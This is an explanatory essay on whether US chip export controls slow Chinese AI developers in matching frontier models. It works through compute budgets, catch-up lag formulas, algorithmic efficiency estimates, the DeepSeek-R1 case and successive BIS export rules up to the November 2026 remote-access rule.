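# Do chip export controls stop Chinese AI developers from matching frontier models?

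## The chain from a frontier advance to a follower's model

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI), partly to keep Chinese companies from matching the strongest American AI models. Analysts disagree about whether the restrictions work. Some argue that a developer short of chips must fall behind, while others argue that the shortage has pushed Chinese engineers to find cheaper methods, which then spread around the world.

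A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. A follower is a developer that reaches a capability after a frontier developer has shown it, and the lag is the time between the two. Most frontier developers are currently American companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and the best-known followers are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot AI.

The question matters even to people with no stake in the rivalry between the United States and China, because Chinese followers often publish their models for anyone to download. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to release it for download on 27 July. *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, an article published in the Interconnects newsletter in the following days, ranked Moonshot third in the world for its best model, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. If followers soon match each advance and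 publish the result, a leading laboratory that races ahead also improves the models that everyone, including criminals, can download some months later. If chip controls keep followers from doing this, racing ahead does not have that side effect.

The speed of the chain matters too. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which the operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can improve their defences before attackers get the same tools. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

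### Training, inference and weights

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. A computer combines the user's input with these numbers, layer after layer, to produce an output. Training sets these numbers. In the first and largest stage, pre-training, a language model predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

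Post-training then refines the model. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so no human needs to score the attempts. Just generating the attempts takes a lot of computing power.

Inference means running the finished model. A single answer takes very little compute compared with training, but a company with millions of users runs inference constantly. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more compute per question.

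All of this is done by multiplying and adding numbers, in quantities far too large for an ordinary processor. AI chips do thousands of these operations at the same time. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. Besides calculating quickly, a useful chip has to fetch weights from memory quickly, which is often the limit on inference, and exchange results quickly with other chips when one training run spans thousands of them. "Compute" means computing power, whether measured in operations, operations per second or chips.

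A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Users can then retrain the model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody monitors them, and the developer cannot recall it.

### The four links

The chain begins when a frontier laboratory shows that something works. This link usually needs the most chips, because the laboratory has to run the attempts that fail as well as the one that succeeds. Followers then learn that it is possible without running those attempts themselves. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities report with case studies of nine models, found that publicity about the capabilities of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in May 2020, sped up later models more than any other factor. DeepMind and Google already had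 the chips, data and engineers to build such a model, but had not yet grasped how useful it would be.

Next the technique becomes known, or the model's outputs become available to copy. A follower can read a paper, work backwards from a product's behaviour, or train its own model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Gathering this knowledge takes few chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. Distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, however, because it needs an existing stronger model. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of distilling on an industrial scale, with millions of exchanges, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, see a cycle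 in which a frontier laboratory jumps ahead, others identify and reverse-engineer the advance, and the gap closes until the next jump.

The follower then has to train a model, which takes many chips, though generally fewer than the pioneer needed. Meta replicated GPT-3 in May 2022, 23 months after the original. Rethink Priorities estimated that compute cost about $6 million for Meta's whole project and $49 million for OpenAI's. Even at the lower cost, access to compute was the main obstacle for developers of models like GPT-3.

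Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a general reason for the discount. As chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient, the investment needed to reach a fixed level of performance keeps falling, which they call the access effect. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, for example, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The same improvements let a fixed investment reach a higher level of performance, which they call the performance effect, so a developer with far more chips can keep reaching new capabilities first.

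Last, the follower releases the weights. This takes no AI chips, but the company or its government could decide against it. For now the Chinese state is in favour, and President Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI in a speech in the same week as Moonshot's announcement. Running the downloaded model does take chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than any single AI chip can hold in memory. But running a model costs much less than developing it. Rethink Priorities estimated that a user could run BLOOM, an open model similar to GPT-3, for 24 hours and generate 150 million words for about $240.

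Release also makes it harder for the controls to succeed. If one follower gets enough chips to train a matching model and publishes it, all the others can download that model. Controls that stop nine Chinese developers but not a tenth may therefore do very little to keep the nine from obtaining a matching model.

### What the controls are

The controls require exporters to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, before they send advanced chips to China. They aim to limit Chinese companies' access to the compute for developing and deploying frontier models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS has both loosened and tightened the rules. In January 2026 it replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips, including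 Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. In May BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for chips meant for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever those companies operate. In November BIS (2026) announced a rule against getting round the restrictions through remote computing. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips that they know will go into a data centre, in any country, that provides Chinese companies with "significant" compute.

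Chip export controls directly affect the training of the follower's model and inference. They do little to limit the spread of published techniques, and they do nothing to stop a Chinese company from posting a file.

### Four possible effects

The controls could have any of four effects, each defined relative to what the same follower would have done without them.

- **Breaking the chain:** the follower never matches the frontier model, however long it has.
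- **Lengthening the lag:** the follower matches the frontier model, but later than it would have.
- **Narrowing the range:** the follower matches some of the frontier model's capabilities and, for want of compute, not others. It might keep up on mathematics problems, say, and fail at software projects that take days.
- **No effect:** the follower matches the same capabilities at the same time as it would have anyway.

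A follower can take longer to catch up and also match fewer of the frontier model's capabilities. These two effects require different evidence, because a lag on one test does not measure the capabilities that the test leaves out.

An observed lag does not show how much of the delay export controls caused. If a Chinese model arrives six months after its American counterpart, the controls may have doubled a three-month lag, or they may have had no effect. Followers also lag without controls. Meta, for example, took 23 months to equal GPT-3 and faced no export restrictions. It is even harder to establish that controls have stopped a follower from matching a model, since a follower that has not matched it yet may do so next year.

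Some simple probability shows why breaking the chain is so much more demanding than lengthening the lag. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, considers an actor who cannot get at a powerful model and has several routes to a substitute, among them independent development, theft, distillation and another developer's release. Suppose each route *j* has a constant rate of success λ<sub>*j*</sub> per year, independent of the others. The rates then add up, and the expected wait until the first success is

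1 / (λ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> + …) years.

Commey developed this calculation to study withholding models, but it also applies to withholding chips. If a follower's own development effort has a rate of 1 per year and its other routes have a combined rate of 0.5, its expected wait is 1/1.5 years, or eight months. Controls that halve the first rate lengthen the wait to a year, and controls that reduce it to zero lengthen the wait to two years. The wait becomes infinite only if every route closes. Assuming that the routes are independent probably understates the follower's wait under controls, since training a distilled model also requires chips and the controls would slow that route too.

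### A constant lag with rising open capability

Open models can get better every year even if their lag behind the frontier never shrinks. If the frontier gains 20 points a year on a single capability scale, and the best open model always reaches each score a fixed time later, the open model also gains 20 points a year.

| | Frontier model | Open model, 6-month lag | Open model, 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
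| Start | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| After 1 year | 120 | 110 | 100 |
| After 2 years | 140 | 130 | 120 |

Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous in the wrong hands at 115 points. The frontier reaches that level after nine months, and the open model reaches it after 15 months with the shorter lag or 21 months with the longer one. Controls that doubled the lag would have given a one-time gain of six months to prepare, but open capability would still rise by 20 points a year.

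In this example the leaders set that pace. If they doubled it from the start, to 40 points a year, the open model would still lag by six months but would cross the danger line after 10.5 months instead of 15. A stable measured lag can therefore look reassuring even when a dangerous capability will become available to everyone sooner.

Toner argues that export controls are a realistic way to reduce how many players can build the huge computing clusters behind the newest models, but a poor way to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach indefinitely, because the cost of reaching it keeps dropping.

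### The two rival arguments

The argument in favour of the controls goes as follows.

1. Matching a frontier model takes a large amount of compute, for experiments and deployment as well as for the final training run.
2. The controls leave Chinese developers with substantially less compute than they would otherwise have.
3. More efficient methods do not make up the shortfall, because American developers can apply the same methods to more chips.
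4. Therefore Chinese developers fall further behind than they otherwise would.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, appeared shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a strong model, V3, for $5.6 million. Lin and Heim compare model development to chemistry, where a laboratory tries many mixtures before it finds the right one, and argue that a developer with more chips can run more experiments. They add that if scarcity produced better innovation, start-ups with little compute would be leading the field.

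The opposing argument starts from the same scarcity.

1. A shortage of chips gives engineers a strong reason to look for methods that use less compute.
2. Chinese engineers find such methods, including some that better-supplied rivals had little reason to look for.
3. The methods, and the models that embody them, spread openly.
4. The savings are large enough to make up for the missing chips.
5. Therefore the controls defeat themselves.

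*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, a 2025 Brookings commentary, argues that "scarcity fosters innovation", but makes its case conditional on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate. Supporters of the argument can also cite *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), which found that Chinese research shifted towards compute-saving techniques after the 2022 controls. The paper reports an association and does not claim to show that the controls caused the shift.

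The two sides agree that the controls make chips scarcer in China. They disagree about how much of the saving is due to that scarcity, and about whether the saving can offset an American advantage in chips when Americans can read the same papers. If every premise of the argument for the controls holds, the controls lengthen China's lag. Showing that they break the chain would require a further premise, for instance that some capabilities need a minimum amount of compute that Chinese developers will never have. If the opposing argument is right, the controls have no effect on the lag or, in the stronger version that Brookings put forward, shorten it.

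## How much compute a follower needs

The case for the controls starts from the premise that matching a frontier model takes a large amount of compute. The amount depends on which parts of the leader's computing work the follower has to repeat. It also depends on how long the follower can wait, because the compute needed for any given capability falls every year.

### The four uses of compute

An AI developer spends compute on experiments, pre-training, reinforcement learning and serving users. Experiments include running small trials, testing new methods, generating artificial training data, and training whole models that the company never releases. Pre-training and reinforcement learning produce the released model and together make up most of what analysts call the final training run.

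People usually quote the cost of the final training run, which is a small part of the total. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Both Chinese companies had disclosed their research and development (R&D) spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run from the number of operations it took, the share of a chip's peak speed that training usually achieves, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour.

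| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent without its Hailuo video models, one of which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. These are also shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a higher share of the operations performed.

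The final run can even shrink while the total grows. GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was heading from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development.)

Developers publish little about how much of a final run's compute goes to reinforcement learning. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, guessed that all post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training in the vast majority of models released up to September 2025. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was an exception.

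Serving users is expensive too. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. A follower that publishes its weights can leave much of the inference to whoever downloads them, but it gives up some of the revenue that would pay for the next model.

### What a follower can skip

A follower that could skip every experiment would need only about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, so a tenfold disadvantage in chips would hardly matter. But MiniMax and Zhipu spent more than three quarters of their R&D compute budgets on something other than final training runs, so they were clearly not skipping most experiments.

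Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final training runs than OpenAI did, because a follower can learn from publications, rumours and how the leader's products behave. MiniMax's share fits this expectation, but Zhipu's does not. The comparison covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, so it is weak evidence either way.

Followers keep experimenting partly because leaders now reveal much less. Pilz and colleagues noted that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. A follower may know that a method works without knowing which data, settings and scale make it work.

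Even so, knowing that something is possible can save a lot of time. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with limited public information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses this case to examine whether a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute can keep up. A gap of that size is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

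The essay points out that a trick narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer laboratory more than the richer one, and American laboratories can copy Chinese methods too, especially when the Chinese models are open. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need to train its own, and if that took three months, the leader would have that time to move ahead. Distillation does favour the follower, and might reduce the compute it needs several-fold. The essay concludes, from what it describes as limited evidence, that the follower's advantages probably do not make up for having a tenth of the compute.

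### Three developers with different budgets

A follower also benefits from coming later. Pilz and colleagues illustrate their access and performance effects with a large investor, a secondary company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. Each keeps its training spending constant and benefits equally from cheaper hardware and better methods.

At first, the large investor, the secondary company and the individual are all unable to train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to train one, then the secondary company, and eventually the individual, which is the access effect. But by the time the individual has Capability X, the performance effect has given the large investor capabilities well beyond it.

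In practice, leading developers increase their spending over time and keep some of their best methods to themselves. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Both practices favor large investors. Smaller investors benefit when performance has a ceiling. For example, once a program reads handwritten digits almost perfectly, a bigger budget improves it very little.

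### A formula for the lag

A short calculation converts this picture into months. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer can increase it with more chips or with better methods. Assume that a model gains a certain capability once its developer has a certain amount of effective compute. At the moment when the leader reaches that capability, suppose that:

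- the leader has *R* times the follower's compute;
- efficiency improves *a*-fold a year, for both of them;
- the follower's compute grows *c*-fold a year.

After *t* years the follower's effective compute has grown by a factor of (*ac*)<sup>*t*</sup>. It catches up with the leader's original level when that growth equals the initial disadvantage:

(*ac*)<sup>*t*</sup> = *R*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives the lag in years:

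lag = ln *R* / (ln *a* + ln *c*)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute lags by about 14 months if its compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency triples every year (ln 10 / (ln 3 + ln 2.5) = 1.14 years). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold over a year, which is close to the growth assumed here.

If the leader's compute also grows 2.5-fold a year, the ratio stays at ten and the follower matches each new advance 14 months later. The lag stays constant as long as the ratio does, however fast both sides grow.

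The lag depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, so large differences in chips produce fairly modest differences in time. Controls that halved the follower's compute once but left its growth rate unchanged would add about four months. Even a hundredfold disadvantage would only double the lag, to 27 months.

If copying and distillation let the follower manage with a third of the compute, the effective ratio in the formula falls from ten to 3.3 and the lag falls from 14 months to about seven. Secrecy lengthens the lag, by a little over three months if each of the leader's methods takes six months to reach the follower.

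Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the follower's dependence on the leader more directly. The follower's progress is the sum of its own research and a "diffusion" term proportional to the remaining gap. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion. If the leader stopped, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. With as much compute as the leader, it would take only 4.4 months. Gan did not estimate these numbers from data, but they show why a follower that relies mostly on copying may still need its own chips to close the last of the gap.

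### What happens when the follower's supply stops growing

If the controls freeze the follower's compute, then *c* = 1 and ln *c* = 0, and the follower can catch up only through better methods. The lag for an advance made today becomes 2.30 / 1.10 = 2.1 years, or about 25 months.

The follower takes even longer to match later advances. If the leader's compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, its lead after one year is 25 to one, and the follower needs about 35 months to match an advance made then. After two years the ratio is 62.5 to one and the lag is about 45 months. Each year that the follower's supply stays frozen therefore adds roughly ten months to the lag, though the follower still matches every advance eventually.

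Less drastic restrictions can have a similar but weaker effect. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If a leader's compute grew fourfold a year and a follower's 2.5-fold, the lag would grow by almost three months a year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest individual training runs has grown faster, at about fivefold a year.

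A follower's lag can grow without the gap in test scores growing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially, with the poorer one's growing more slowly. The paper proves that the gap eventually shrinks to zero on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On measures without an upper limit, under mild conditions, the gap vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

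In their example, two software engineers use AI to write code. One checks the code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. As the leader's and the follower's models both approach 100 per cent accuracy, that engineer will notice less and less difference between them. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the model can complete reliably, and will keep noticing a difference. Whether a frozen supply of chips matters therefore depends partly on whether the capability has a ceiling that both developers can reach.

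### How fast efficiency improves

The threefold yearly gain used above comes from a 2024 study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. More recent estimates are mostly higher. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives their range as threefold to sixtyfold a year, though a few estimates fall below threefold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag if the follower's compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Lag with frozen compute, advance made today | Lag with frozen compute, advance made in a year |
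|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 20 months | 59 months | 82 months |
| 3× | 14 months | 25 months | 35 months |
| 6× | 10 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| 10× | 9 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 16× | 7 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 60× | 6 months | 7 months | 9 months |

All rows assume that the leader starts with ten times the follower's compute, and the last column also assumes that the leader's compute grows 2.5-fold a year. Freezing the follower's supply delays its next match by 11 months at a threefold yearly gain, but by just over a month at a sixtyfold gain. People may disagree about the controls only because they assume different rates of gain.

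The sixfold rate is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combined many tests into one capability scale. Its estimates ranged from no gain to fiftyfold, depending on which family of models was used for calibration. The tenfold rate is the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. That survey attributes much of the gain to better training data. It also warns that most estimates wrongly treat all laboratories as equally efficient at any given time.

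Scher produced the two highest figures by measuring how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls once one model has reached it, which is closer to what a follower needs to know. For each of several scores, Scher found the models released since 2023 that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median rate of decline was sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average was nearly sixtyfold. As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with about a tenth of the training compute.

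Readers objected that the method was unreliable because the rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. One suspected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at sixteenfold and the average fell to 44-fold. It is harder to dismiss the objections that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests themselves, and that many now use extra compute to reason at length before answering, which a count of training compute leaves out. Scher's overall estimate was twentyfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to two-hundredfold.

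A catch-up rate of this kind is the natural one to use for a follower, but it already includes the savings from distillation and from knowing what works, so reducing *R* for the same savings would count them twice. The rate also covers only the final training run, and a follower that needs little compute for that run still needs compute for its experiments.

### Do efficiency gains help everyone equally?

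The formula assumes that a better method multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested this assumption and found that the largest gains depend on scale.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the same 2024 study's estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model and swapped out its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute it then needed to predict text as accurately. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements reduced it by less than a factor of ten, which was less than the product of their separate effects.

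The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. The LSTM, which was the standard design before 2017, reads text one fragment at a time. The Transformer, which underlies today's language models, processes many fragments at once. The Transformer was about eight times as efficient at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher level, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating this trend to the compute developers typically used for notable models in 2023 gave a factor of 352.

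A second improvement, DeepMind's 2022 method for balancing model size against the amount of training text, also gives larger gains at larger scale. These two improvements account for 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Counting all improvements, Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. At very small scale, the total might be only twentyfold.

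The main weakness is that the conclusions are extrapolated from experiments on tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters, to training runs many thousands of times as large. Epoch AI called this extrapolation heroic but still gave the result considerable weight. The team also did no experiments on data quality, and its analysis stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

If the result holds, part of the measured yearly gain comes from developers running the same methods at ever larger scale, which a follower whose supply of chips has stopped growing cannot do. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when model size and the amount of training data were held fixed. At that rate, shown in the first row of the table, a freeze produces a lag of almost five years.

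If nobody invented anything new and all the measured gains came from scaling up existing methods, a follower with frozen compute would never close a tenfold gap. One whose compute grew 2.5-fold a year would close it in 30 months through chips alone. This is one way a chip freeze could prevent a follower from catching up rather than just delay it, though nothing in the evidence suggests that invention has stopped.

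Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, emphasise gains that do not need scale. They trained two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and counted how many training steps each technique saved. Three techniques they class as independent of compute made the smaller model 3.5 times as efficient. Two others they class as dependent on compute, both of which reduce the computation a model uses to relate words to one another, made the smaller model worse and left the larger one roughly unchanged.

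Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware restrictions can slow progress but cannot stop it. That seems right, although their results suggest that the three techniques they call compute-independent would give a follower only limited help. The combined gain from these techniques fell from 3.5-fold in the smaller model to 1.8-fold in one twice the size. Two model sizes cannot establish a trend, but the drop suggests that the gain depends on scale. In their review of earlier research, they also credit the Transformer with a gain of 20 to 50 times, compared with about 1.7 times each for two of the compute-independent techniques.

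Large-scale compute helps developers discover methods as well as use them. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a developer with few chips could easily discard a method that pays off only in large models, because it may look unpromising in a small test. A follower avoids this problem if the leader has already published the method or shown that it works.

### DeepSeek-R1

The quickest well-known case of a follower reproducing a new kind of model began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason step by step, and showed that the model's results improved when it spent longer reasoning. It did not publish the weights or the training recipe.

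Four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of similar performance. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* reports that DeepSeek charged about 4 per cent of OpenAI's price for access and published the weights along with detailed information about the training process. Other developers could then work from DeepSeek's published method.

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, the company put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $294,000, not counting the $5.6 million it reported for training V3. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, including those for V3, and guesses that o1 took about ten times as many.

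By the formula, closing a tenfold gap in four months would require effective compute to grow a thousandfold a year, which steady progress cannot explain. A better explanation is that the new step took little compute for anyone who already had a strong base model, so the main obstacle was not knowing whether it would work. OpenAI removed that obstacle by releasing o1. The four months also understate the real lag, because OpenAI must have had a working version before it announced one. The estimate of o1's compute is speculative too.

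R1 is good evidence that a follower can reproduce the first model of a new kind with much less compute than the leader. It is weaker evidence about later models of that kind, built after leaders have spent heavily on scaling up the method. Epoch AI argues that distilling a leader's answers is unlikely to replace that spending entirely, because strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. A follower with nothing comparable to V3 would also have had to train such a model first, at a cost many times the $294,000.

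## How far the controls have limited Chinese developers' compute

Export controls can delay Chinese developers only by leaving them with less compute than they would otherwise have. The controls have done this, but they have large gaps. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that Chinese developers still had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in spring 2026. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022.) A little over a third of this compute was in data centres outside China, which Chinese companies used remotely. Just under a third came from Chinese chipmakers, and legal imports and smuggling supplied the rest in nearly equal parts.

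### The rules up to early 2026

The October 2022 rules restricted chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia had to stop selling its A100 in China, but fast chips with slower links were still legal, so it made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. These calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100. For a year, Chinese companies could legally buy chips that calculated nearly as fast as the best American ones.

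In October 2023 BIS tightened the limit on calculating speed, which ended sales of both. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15 per cent of the calculating speed of its H200 but very fast memory. ChinaTalk's estimates, which draw largely on Epoch AI's sales data, show how much Chinese companies bought before each ban:

| Chip | Period of legal sale | Chips bought | H100-equivalents |
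|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |

Including some purchases from Nvidia's rival AMD, the total is about 460,000 H100-equivalents. The later bans did not remove any of these chips. The total also understates how useful the H20s are, because it leaves out their fast memory. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for serving users. It should also suit the part of reinforcement learning in which the model generates attempts, since both tasks are inference.

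In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the H20 to China. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited imports itself, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but BIS said in May that it would not enforce the rule.

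In January 2026, BIS eased its restrictions on exporting the H200, which calculates about as fast as an H100, to China, but attached conditions. Under the Federal Register notice, for example, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers, and the buyer must screen for unauthorised remote users.

Beijing has been reluctant to let the H200s in. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of them were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. China had admitted some, including roughly 10,000 for each of several big internet companies, but had not approved large-scale imports. The stored chips amount to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than all the legal purchases ChinaTalk counted and about a fifth of China's total supply. This part of the shortage is Beijing's choice,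 so it is weak evidence of how much the American rules limit Chinese compute.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies barred from buying H100s could legally rent thousands of them in Malaysia until November 2026. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule on remote access took effect on 19 November. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

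The licence requirement covers data centres that serve companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. It applies once a site provides them with "significant" compute, meaning more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

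An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by splitting a customer's work across several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies to the combined compute of "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work as a unified whole. The rule also covers chips that reach a data centre for a permitted purpose and are later used to serve Chinese customers. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable.

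Exporters also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to be stops on the way to China. They don't need one for customers headquartered in the US if they report the shipments every month, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and further licence requirements.

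Several things remain outside the rule:

- **Small deployments.** A data centre can still provide compute below the threshold. This is not much use for replacing large clusters, though. Chinese companies would need about 1,350 separate, unlinked data centres to get the million or so H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk thinks they use abroad.
- **Recommendation systems.** Online shops and social media companies may use chips to choose which products or videos to show. The same chips can often train language models, so this exemption depends on someone checking what the customer actually runs.
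- **Data centres in the United States.** Chinese companies may still build these and use them from abroad, according to Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis. A chip installed in America has not been exported.

The rule seems to have had a considerable early effect on suppliers. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. How much compute Chinese companies lose will depend on the licences BIS grants.

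### Compute outside China

ChinaTalk's breakdown predates the November rule.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Offshore compute | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | |

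A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from the compute China would need to train and run its models, and also got roughly 2.8 million. The agreement is reassuring because the two writers compared results only after finishing, but the writer of the supply-side count still trusts the total only to within an order of magnitude. ChinaTalk also wants the US government to make cloud companies identify their customers, and a large, uncertain offshore figure helps that case.

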